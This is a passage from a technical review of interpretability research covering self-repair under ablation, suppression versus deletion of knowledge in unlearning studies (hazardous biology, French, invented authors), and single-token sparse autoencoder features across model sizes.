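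McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. One layer at a time, they replaced the output at the last token with the output from other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

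They found two reasons why removing a layer can have little effect. First, later attention layers can compensate. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Second, some of the late blocks that process each token separately normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that supplies a large part of a factual answer can therefore look fairly unimportant when an auditor removes it.

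McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a one-line model, y = x + f, where x equals some signal u on an ordinary run. If f = −x, the later component always cancels x, and y is zero with or without an ablation. If f is zero while x is intact but becomes u when x is ablated, y is always u. Ablating x has no total effect in either case, so the null result doesn't establish whether the model normally uses x. In the first case the output never depended on x, but in the second it came entirely from x until the auditor intervened.

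Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the total effect of ablating a head minus the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, the direct effect of ablating it is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the total effect is −0.2 and self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many of the later heads of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. It was usually partial, but it varied so much from token to token that it sometimes more than offset the direct effect.

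Part of it involves no other component at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual vector by a scale S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything left in the vector counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change is

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the total effect is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change of scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling typically offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

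Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual neurons that normally oppose an earlier component. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and they concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

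### The dose account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components always respond to an earlier component in fixed proportion, rather than switching on when it is removed. On this account, an ablation only changes what the later components are responding to.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, the core, that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the core's signal in steps. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v gives the dose

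λ = (v − m) / ((a − a′)/2)

The dose is 1 when the neuron has its own natural value, 0 at the midpoint, where it doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it has the partner's value. At each dose, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and the slope γ is the strength of the response. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which opposes the core, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

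To see how a counterweight produces apparent repair, consider a simple example in which the margin between the right and wrong verdicts is the sum of three contributions. The core contributes λ, the rest of the model contributes 1.5, and the third contribution comes from a counterweight with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.4.

| Dose λ | Core | Counterweight (0.1 − 0.4λ) | Rest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
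| 1 (unedited) | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| −1 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Moving the core to the midpoint removes its contribution of 1.0, but the margin falls by only 0.6 because the counterweight offsets the other 0.4. The other rows show that the counterweight offsets 40% of every change in the core, so its response to the ablation isn't special. An auditor who ran only this ablation would see the counterweight switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might well mistake it for a backup.

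Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. At these new doses, the typical error was within 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. They also found that components whose weights were better aligned with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, which supports the claim that the response exists before any ablation.

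In a standard ablation, the auditor doesn't choose the dose, which depends on the activations on the two statements. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value. If the activations are 5 and −3, the same ablation gives −0.25, close to neutral. If a dictionary feature is active on one statement and zero on the other, ablating it always gives a dose of exactly −1, the same as patching in the other statement's value. But Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and other directions read from the weights, so it is an open question whether dictionary features follow the same law.

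If the law holds for a given component, it changes what a null result means. If the slopes of the counterweights in the example added up to −1, no dose between −1 and 1 would move the margin, because later components cancel the core's signal in the unedited model too. The core would represent the truth of the statement but have no net influence on the verdict, so an auditor could correctly report that the model doesn't use this signal. That report would be wrong if the margin stayed put because of a true backup, which contributes only after the core's signal is lost. A single ablation can't distinguish the two cases, but a series of partial ablations might, since a backup that switches on at some threshold would produce a bend in the margin's response instead of a straight line.

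The evidence doesn't yet show that all self-repair is of the first kind. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer token, and selected later components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. The law also fails beyond the natural range, where the response levels off. They did find the law in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, where seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed it, all as counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's work, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector.

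### Compensation and model size

None of these studies shows compensation growing with model size. McGrath and colleagues tested only one model size. Rushing and Nanda tested several and found self-repair in all of them, but reported no trend with size. The four models in the true-or-false experiment are similar in size and come from different companies.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. They ablated the attention heads that retrieve the right name, adjusting the ablation so that each model lost a similar direct contribution, and measured how far the margin between the two names fell. The last column below shows the difference between the lost direct contribution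 and the fall in the margin, as a share of the lost direct contribution.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost (logits) | Fall in the margin (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, the margin was slightly larger after the ablation than before. An auditor who removed these heads from the 410M model and looked only at its answers would conclude that the heads play no part in the task. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. Most of the change occurs between 1.4B and 2.8B, rather than gradually as models get larger.

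Much of the difference comes from heads that act like the counterweights above. They lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they lower it less when the earlier heads are removed. This effect can be much larger in the 410M model, because these heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, or 25% of it, when the model is unedited, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12B model.

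The larger models still compensate. When Gupta and colleagues held selected responding heads in the 12B model at their original values, the loss grew by a further 0.3 logits, although the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07. They suggest that other heads may respond in the opposite direction and cancel most of the benefit, but they haven't tested this. The helpful response was also more spread out, with 34 heads supplying 90% of it in the 12B model, compared with a single head in the 1B model. As models get larger, more heads respond but they restore a smaller share of the answer, so the number of responding heads is a misleading measure of compensation.

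This is good evidence against assuming that larger models always compensate more for ablation, but it covers only one task, which requires no stored knowledge. Gupta and colleagues had only one trained model at each size, although they saw a similar trend in a second family, OPT. They ablated attention heads, so a controlled test with dictionary features is still missing. The closest available test is Guo and colleagues' ablation of features chosen by gradient, which had an average effect of 2.17 standard deviations in Gemma 2 9B and 0.51 in Gemma 2 2B. That result also gives no sign of stronger compensation in the larger model, but it is weak evidence because the two models had different dictionaries and features.

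If the Pythia pattern extends to features, a null result should be trusted less in a small model than in a larger one. If an ablation has no effect at 410M and a clear effect at 12B, an auditor might report that only the larger model uses the component, when the smaller one may use it too and its later layers may have compensated for the loss.

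## Biology and French: is the knowledge gone or only unspoken?

When an intervention makes a model fail, the model may still contain the knowledge it has stopped expressing. Researchers have tested this on hazardous biology, French and facts about invented authors, and mostly found that the knowledge was still there. They call this *suppression*, meaning that the information remains in the model's internal state but no longer reaches the output. *Deletion* means that no layer holds the information any more.

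### Pushing biology features below zero

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove knowledge through features. They used two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and the biology part of a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as genetics and virology. Gemma 2B got 44% of them right, but guessing would give 25%, so they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B. The filter removes questions that a model got right only because it favours the letter A, but not those where it always picks the correct option because of its wording.

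One feature in the older model was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues took a question that activated it and set the feature to lower and lower values wherever it was active. At zero, the ordinary ablation, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. The probability began to shift between −10 and −15. At around −20, the model gave more than 0.99 to one of the wrong options, and its scores on unrelated subjects had not dropped.

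The highest value of this feature on the benchmark's text was about 11, and it never goes below zero on its own, so −20 is far outside its natural range. Other features or self-repair may have preserved the answer when the feature was set to zero, so that result doesn't show that the model made no use of the feature. The failure at −20 shows that a strong artificial signal can override the answer, but not that the knowledge behind it is gone.

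A model that had lost the fact should guess, which would give about six right answers across the 24 orders of the answer choices. The edited model got five right, which is consistent with guessing, but it was almost certain of a wrong answer in the original order. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying a piece of knowledge from replacing it with something false, and say it isn't clear which is easier or more desirable.

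The larger test on Gemma 2 2B set 10 to 50 features to negative values at once and compared the results with RMU, a method that retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its internal state on hazardous text. The two methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. The feature edits lowered accuracy more in history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text less. In the older Gemma, RMU also raised the share of questions answered "A" from 25% to 62%, which forgetting virology would not explain.

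Farrell and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the direction of the push mattered or only its timing. Whenever a biology feature became active, they pushed the model along the direction of an unrelated feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the biology score much less and did more damage elsewhere, so the direction mattered. In the older Gemma, random directions worked just as well. The biology features in that model seem to have served mainly to detect biology, and almost any large push at the right moment spoiled the answer. Both models have about 2 billion parameters, so edits can succeed for different reasons in models of similar size.

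### An edit that applies only to biology

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, turned the alarm into an explicit part of the method, which they call Dynamic SAE Guardrails. They chose features whose average squared activation was much higher on hazardous biology texts than on Wikipedia. For an input x, they then computed

ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / (all tokens in x)

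If ρ(x) is above a threshold, the method sets all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token; otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. The threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ(x) on Wikipedia text, so about one Wikipedia passage in twenty triggers the edit.

The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B. The unedited model gets 100% on both sets because they kept only questions it answered correctly in every order. For each method, they picked the setting that lowered the biology score most while keeping the unrelated score at 99% or more.

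| Method | Hazardous biology still right | Unrelated questions still right |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' feature edit | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

This is a large improvement, and 29.6% is close to guessing. Part of it comes from choosing better features, which lowered the biology score by 8% on average even without the threshold. The rest comes from the threshold, which also changes what the last column measures. The edit is normally off during a history question, so a score of 99.3% mostly shows that history questions rarely trigger it, and is little evidence of what the edit does to the model when it is on. When Muhamed and colleagues ran the edit without the threshold, strengths above 100 lowered the unrelated scores as well. The unrelated questions also contain no biology, so a method that ruined every biology answer,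 including harmless ones, would do equally well.

Strong edits can damage a model's replies in general. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing a single feature of Qwen3 1.7B at a strength of 1,000 left only 29% of replies reasonably varied and free of repeated phrases, but an automatic check for broken text flagged only 10% of the replies. At a strength of 500, 90% of the replies were intact. Strengths don't carry over from one dictionary to another, but an auditor who sees a model fail a biology question under a strong edit should check whether it can still answer other questions under the same edit.

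Even a perfectly clean edit wouldn't delete anything. For any input below the threshold, the model runs exactly as it did before, with its knowledge of biology intact. Muhamed and colleagues say their method does not guarantee complete removal, and one of their tests supports this. They trained Gemma on a set of books and then applied the guardrails. The model's score on questions about the books fell by 95%, but on a test of whether it had seen the text, its familiarity was still clearly above the benchmark's limit for a model that had forgotten it.

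*CRISP* (2026) tries to make the change permanent, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can undo an edit that acts only while the model runs. It finds features associated with the unwanted subject and trains the model to keep them inactive. It outperformed earlier methods on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark in two models, and it preserved their abilities in related harmless subjects, which the unrelated questions above could not test. But an inactive feature is weak evidence that the information is gone. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted features stay fixed.

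### A model that stops writing French

A multiple-choice question tests both finding an answer and giving it, so a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. With a language, understanding and production are easier to test separately, because a model can read French without writing any. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used this distinction to test whether an intervention removes what a model knows or only what it generates.

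The study ablated a single feature specific to French in Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could produce, understand and translate the language. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, remained intact. Someone who tested only production would have concluded that the ablation removed the model's knowledge of French.

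The separate tests matter because the possible explanations predict different patterns of failure:

| Test | Only French output is blocked | Knowledge of French is gone | The whole model is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paragraph in French | fails | fails | gets worse |
| Answer in English about a French text | passes | fails | gets worse |
| Translate French into English | passes | fails | gets worse |
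| Translate English into French | fails | fails | gets worse |
| General test in English | passes | passes | gets worse |

Production tests can't distinguish the first two explanations, since both predict failure. Translation tests are informative only if the auditor reports the two directions separately. If one direction works perfectly and the other fails completely, the average could be half the normal score and look like partial forgetting.

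The published abstract gives no scores and doesn't specify which of the five sizes of Gemma 3 the study used, so the finding could come from a small or a large model. The dictionaries described in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cover all five sizes, so repeating the ablation across the family should be fairly easy.

Other work makes it plausible that such a feature selects the output language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature in one layer switched the output of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. The switch succeeded up to 90% of the time and largely preserved the meaning. If the French feature also selects the language, it probably doesn't store French vocabulary and grammar, so ablating it was unlikely to remove them. The workshop study concludes that feature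 interventions are shallow and bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. Its French result is a good counterexample to claims that ablation removes knowledge, but one language feature can't show that every feature intervention works this way.

Writing French may simply be harder than reading it, in which case any mild damage would stop the writing first. The best evidence against this would be an intervention that impaired reading but spared writing. *Translation Heads* (2026) comes close with an intervention on attention heads, rather than dictionary features, in Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers ablated the 1% of heads chosen for their role in identifying the target language, translations into French began to mix in English and other languages. When they ablated a different 1%, chosen for their role in carrying over the meaning, the model kept writing French but left out or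 distorted parts of the content. Each ability can therefore fail without the other, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. However, the second ability is preserving meaning, which isn't quite the same as comprehension.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) argues the opposite, that language models entangle reading and writing in a single code. Its ablation experiment was designed to compare the damage to each, but the researchers withdrew two of its main measures after finding that one depended on an arbitrary scale and the other on a term that both scores shared. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against the French result, but its design is still worth copying. It compares ablations that disturb the model's predictions equally, and it uses graded scores, which can reveal a large loss of comprehension that a pass mark would hide if the model started well above it.

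Ablation results alone can also make a feature look more specific than it is. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 22 features that appeared in all four of its searches for translation features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Only one feature in each model generally improved translation when amplified and worsened it when ablated. Ablating another feature lowered a standard translation score by 8 to 15 points, but amplifying it also lowered the score slightly. The model may need that feature for something more general than translation.

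### Facts that return in another language

The hazardous-biology and French studies edit knowledge that models learned from huge amounts of text, so it is hard to say what a model without that knowledge would do. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* by using 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They taught these facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B in one of five languages, then trained the models to say "I don't know" when asked about two of the invented authors. Unlike the feature edits, this training changes the models' weights.

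The result depended heavily on the language used for unlearning. When Qwen learned the facts in English, it answered 93% of the English questions about the chosen authors correctly. Unlearning in English reduced this to 3%, but unlearning in German left it at 76% and unlearning in Chinese at 86%. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found the same pattern across ten languages with a different unlearning method. The probability of the right English answers was 0.98 before unlearning, 0.00 after unlearning in English and 0.71 after unlearning in Hindi. For a model that had never seen the facts, it was 0.09. The lower figure after unlearning in English suggests that the model had learned to avoid the right answers, rather than simply not knowing them.

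Xiang and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and output as in the French study. Before any unlearning, the Qwen model that had learned the facts in English got only 11% of them right when it answered German questions in German. When they told it to answer the same questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could retrieve the facts from German questions but usually failed to express them in German.

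To test whether the unlearned facts were still present, the researchers estimated the dense direction in which unlearning shifts the model's internal state, then reversed the shift while the model ran. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random directions of the same size recovered much less. The researchers computed the dense direction without using the forgotten authors, so it could not have contained the answers. The models could not have guessed the answers either, because those authors are fictional, so the facts must have been in the unlearned models.

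The percentages deserve less weight because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength that worked best on the forgotten questions, to measure the worst case for privacy. There were also only 40 of these questions, about two authors. The half that wasn't recovered in Qwen isn't necessarily deleted, since a better method might recover more of it. The difference between the two models isn't evidence about the effect of size, because they come from different families and have 7 and 9 billion parameters.

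The location of the suppression is less certain. The model's internal states before and after unlearning pointed in almost the same direction through most of the network and diverged only in later layers. Xiang and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning acts mainly on how the model produces its answer. But a small change that matters can leave average similarity high, and when they plotted the states for Chinese questions along the two main directions of variation, the models before and after unlearning were already clearly separate by layer 10.

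### Measuring what remains

Recovering an answer proves that it was there, but failing to recover one proves very little. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure the remaining information directly. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the set that the model should forget, B be the original model's internal state on that text, and U the unlearned model's. The information that each state carries about Y splits into a part found only there and a part that both share:

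I(Y; B) = only in B + shared

I(Y; U) = only in U + shared

Goel and colleagues call the part found only in B *unlearned knowledge* and the shared part *residual knowledge*. They estimate the shared part by training two simple classifiers, one on each model's last hidden layer, to predict Y while agreeing with each other. Because Y is a yes-or-no label, neither quantity can exceed one bit. Here are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the invented authors. "Forget quality" is the usual score based on the model's outputs; higher is better.

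| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the data | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The model retrained without the data has almost no measured residual knowledge, while all five unlearning methods leave much more. Ranking the methods by their outputs can also give the wrong order. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, RMU had a lower forget quality than NPO (0.56 against 0.73) but less than a third of NPO's residual knowledge.

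The exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking. By the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the original model. Every method starts from the same model, so the sum should be the same for each, but in the Llama results it ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

The label Y creates a more important limitation. A classifier that predicts Y shows that the model treats a text as familiar, but a model can recognise an author's name without retaining anything from the author's books. Goel and colleagues found that residual knowledge correlates with the success of attempts to undo unlearning, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71 depending on the model and the attempt. The measure is therefore somewhat related to the facts themselves, but an auditor can't read 0.41 bits as the share of facts that remain.

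Farrell and colleagues' estimate of residual knowledge is also a lower bound, so it can show that a model still has the knowledge but not that the knowledge is gone. RMU had the lowest estimate in all three models, yet their paper cites earlier work that recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge from a model edited with RMU.

### A recovery test that may supply the answer

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used dictionary features to distinguish the two outcomes. They studied an image classifier, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, so their results don't directly concern language models. After 12 different methods had made the classifier forget a category such as birds, they took the features for that category and moved their values towards those of the original model on the same pictures:

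new value = unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value)

If the classifier then recognised birds again, they concluded that the method had only suppressed the category. Most methods failed this test. When they tested one of these, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100%.

But the retrained model very nearly did so too. Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned it without any pictures from the bird category, and it recognised 0% of the birds before the edit and up to 99.6% after it. They explain that the classifier had learned about birds during its earlier general training, which this retraining did not undo. That is probably part of the explanation. However, the edit also copies values from a model that recognises the bird in the same picture, and with α set to 10 it moves each feature by ten times the difference between the two models' values. The later layers may be responding to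 a bird signal that the edit added. Xiang and colleagues' test doesn't have this weakness, because their direction came from other authors.

One method, which resets some of the classifier's layers, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. It could also mean that the reset layers can no longer read the features, whether or not earlier layers still produce them.

### What a certificate of absence would have to rule out

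To certify that a model doesn't know French, an auditor would need more evidence than its failure to write French, as the ablated Gemma shows. The auditor would also have to rule out comprehension, translation in each direction, and the use of French information in English answers. For a fact, the equivalent is to ask in several languages and formats. The failures would have to be specific to French, since a model that can't answer anything gives no evidence about French. The auditor would also have to know whether the model runs the same way on every input, because tests that set off a guardrail don't show what the model does when the guardrail is off.

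Tests of the internal state have gaps of their own, because feature edits never reach the error term. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) therefore proposes the dictionary's fidelity as a limit on what such an analysis can establish. With r for the residual vector and r̂ for its reconstruction,

fidelity = 1 − ‖r̂ − r‖ / ‖r‖

If the vector has length 100 and the error has length 20, the fidelity is 0.8, and the error could still contain enough French to matter after the auditor had ablated every French feature. The auditor would need to search the whole vector, in more than one layer. Goel and colleagues' bit counts would also need to cover more than one layer, since they come from the last hidden layer, where information present in earlier layers can no longer be readable.

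All of these tests require knowing how a model without the knowledge would behave. With invented authors, a developer can find out by training a model that never saw them. This comparison is useful because, in the results above, such a model still gives the right answers a probability of 0.09 rather than zero. For French or virology, the developer would have to retrain a large model without the relevant text. Even then, the model might work out some of the missing virology facts from ordinary biology.

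The tests also need to be sensitive enough to find hidden knowledge. An auditor could check this on a model with its French feature ablated, which can't write French but is known to understand it. If the tests miss that knowledge, they can't be used to certify that any other model lacks knowledge. Passing this check would make a negative result on a new model more credible, although the result would still apply only to the kinds of hiding the auditor had thought to try.

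### When suppression is enough

Farrell and colleagues accept that their edits leave the knowledge in the weights, but argue that this may not matter if people can reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. Muhamed and colleagues make the same case for their guardrails. A developer who wants a public chatbot to stop answering hazardous biology questions needs it to fail reliably on those questions and work normally on others. Whether layer 12 still contains the information matters less. For a service that must reply only in English, suppressing French output is better than deleting French, because the model can still understand customers who write in French.

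The argument fails when other people have the weights, since they can run the model without the edit. It also doesn't fit a legal duty to erase someone's data well. Goel and colleagues argue that laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation call for removing the information from the model's internal state as well as its answers. Suppressed knowledge can also still affect a model's other answers. Gemma without its French feature still understands French, so French text in a document can influence its English answers. The chatbot's developer can reasonably certify that it doesn't answer a tested class of questions through a particular interface, but that wouldn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

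## Single-word features in six models: model size or dictionary?

To check whether a result holds at another model size, an auditor has to find the same feature in two dictionaries, and usually nobody can be sure which features correspond. Features that respond to a single word avoid part of this problem. If a feature is active on "Manhattan" and almost nothing else, we can have little doubt about what it should mean in any model that reads English. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such features to compare six models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Gemma 2 9B. They found that ablating one usually lowers the model's score for the word, and that these features are rarer in larger models. The first result is solid, though the effects are often tiny. The second depends heavily on the dictionaries and on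 how one counts the features.

### Finding the features

The public dictionaries for the six models contain 3.9 million features. For each feature, Cho and colleagues took the 20 tokens with the highest activations. With v₁ and v₂ for the two highest activations, they computed

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

purity = share of the 20 tokens that are the same word or a variant of it

A feature counts as single-word if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a complete word. For example, a feature for "triangle" in GPT-2 small has a gap of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91, and its other top tokens include "triangles" and "triangular". The rule is slightly loose, since a feature for "Parks" also passes with "parking" and "Recreation" among its top tokens.

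This detector finds almost nothing in LlamaScope, the dictionaries used for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a conversion step after training that changed the activations. So for the ablations they used a second detector, which ignores activations and compares each feature's direction with every token's embedding (the vector the model assigns to the token before the first layer). It selects a feature if its best match has a cosine above 0.2 and its gap, now computed from the two best cosines, is in the top 1% for that layer. All 2,872 features it selected in Llama were active on their word at least once in the test text.

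### What the ablation measures

Cho and colleagues subtracted a selected feature's contribution from the residual vector at each token where the feature was active, then ran the rest of the model. They recorded the average change in the logit of the feature's word over those tokens. As controls, they used random features from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of the selected feature's, so that a larger edit could not by itself explain a larger effect. In 178 of 208 layers, counted across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing the single-word features lowered their word's logit significantly more than removing the controls did.

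A significant effect can still be very small. In Gemma 2 2B with Google's dictionaries, the median change was −0.0024 logits, which lowers the odds of the word by about 0.24%. The average change in the last quarter of the layers was much larger, at −0.262 logits.

The measure is also an odd way to audit what a model knows. At the token "Manhattan", the model is predicting the next token, so the test shows how much less likely the model becomes to write "Manhattan" again. It doesn't show whether the model still represents the word it just read, let alone whether it knows where Manhattan is.

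Some of the effect is direct, because subtracting a feature that points towards a word in the output lowers that word's logit even if no later layer uses the feature. In GPT-2 small, 89% of the single-word features found by the first detector point more strongly towards their own word than towards any other when read directly as an output. Random features with unrelated directions don't control for this, so Cho and colleagues ran another test in which the controls were the remaining features with directions closest to the word's embedding. The single-word features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama, however, the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features, even though the directions were far from matching closely.

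### Do single-word features become rarer in larger models?

In the published trend, single-word features make up 1.48% of features in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Cho and colleagues caution that three points can't establish the shape of a curve. They also give GPT-2 no weight as evidence because it differs from the two Gemma models in too many ways, which leaves only the comparison between those two.

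The percentages are also calculated in an unusual way. The 1.48% comes from dividing 364 features, found across all 12 layers of GPT-2, by the 24,576 features of a single layer. Those 364 features are 0.12% of all the features in GPT-2's dictionaries. If the Gemma figures follow the same definition, they correspond to roughly 77 features in the whole 2B model and 23 in the whole 9B model. These counts are small and depend on a strict cut-off.

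The second detector gives different results. Its shares below are the published counts divided by the total number of features in all the layers tested.

| Model | Dictionaries | Features per layer | First detector (share of one layer) | Second detector (share of all features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | res-jb | 24,576 | 1.48% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 16,384 | – | 0.75% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 32,768 | – | 0.28% |
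| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 16,384 | 0.47% | 0.62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 32,768 | – | 0.56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 16,384 | 0.14% | 0.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 32,768 | near zero | 0.27% |

The threefold fall in the share of single-word features is much smaller between the two Gemma 2 models, where the share drops only from 0.62% to 0.55%. The share declines from 1B to 9B with Google's dictionaries but doubles from 1B to 2B with the volunteer-trained BatchTopK dictionaries, so an auditor could report either trend depending on which dictionaries they used. The choice of detector also matters. Single-word features are 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama by the first detector's count, but only twice as common by the second's.

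The second detector can't settle this question, however, because its top-1% rule caps the share in every layer at 1%, no matter how many single-word features the dictionary contains. Cho and colleagues found nearly equal shares, 0.92% to 0.99%, in six differently designed dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that the design hardly matters there. But these shares are all just under the cap, so they are similar mostly because of the rule.

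The reported decline in the first layer is even steeper, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%, but it appears to mix the two detectors. The 0.50% for Gemma 2 2B matches the second detector's count of 82 of 16,384 features. The same detector found 76 features (0.46%) in the first layer of the 9B model.

### How a fixed width could produce the decline

Even if the first detector's decline is real, we can't tell whether it comes from model size or relative dictionary width, because the dictionaries get narrower relative to the residual vector as the models get larger. GPT-2 small has 32 dictionary features per coordinate of the residual vector. Google's dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer for both Gemma 2 models, but the residual vector has 2,304 coordinates in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger, so the number of features per coordinate falls from 7.1 to 4.6.

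A hypothetical dictionary with room for ten features shows how this could make single-word features disappear. A small model's layer represents six broad patterns, such as "text in French", and four individual words, so each gets a feature. A larger model's layer represents the same four words and nine broad patterns. Training the dictionary minimises reconstruction error, and a feature for a broad pattern that occurs in every paragraph reduces the error more than a feature for a word that occurs once in a thousand pages. The nine patterns therefore each get a feature, leaving one for the words. The share of single-word features drops from 40% to 10%, even though the larger model represents all four words exactly as the smaller one did.

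Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that if a dictionary has fewer features than the layer has concepts, either some concepts have no feature or some features cover several concepts. In the second case, "Manhattan" may share a feature with other place names, and the detector would be right to reject that feature.

Cho and colleagues measured the effect of width in GPT-2 small. Widening the dictionary from 4 to 32 times the length of the residual vector raised the share of single-word features from 0.8% to 1.48%, roughly in proportion to the width raised to the power 0.3. Applying this rule to the two Gemmas gives

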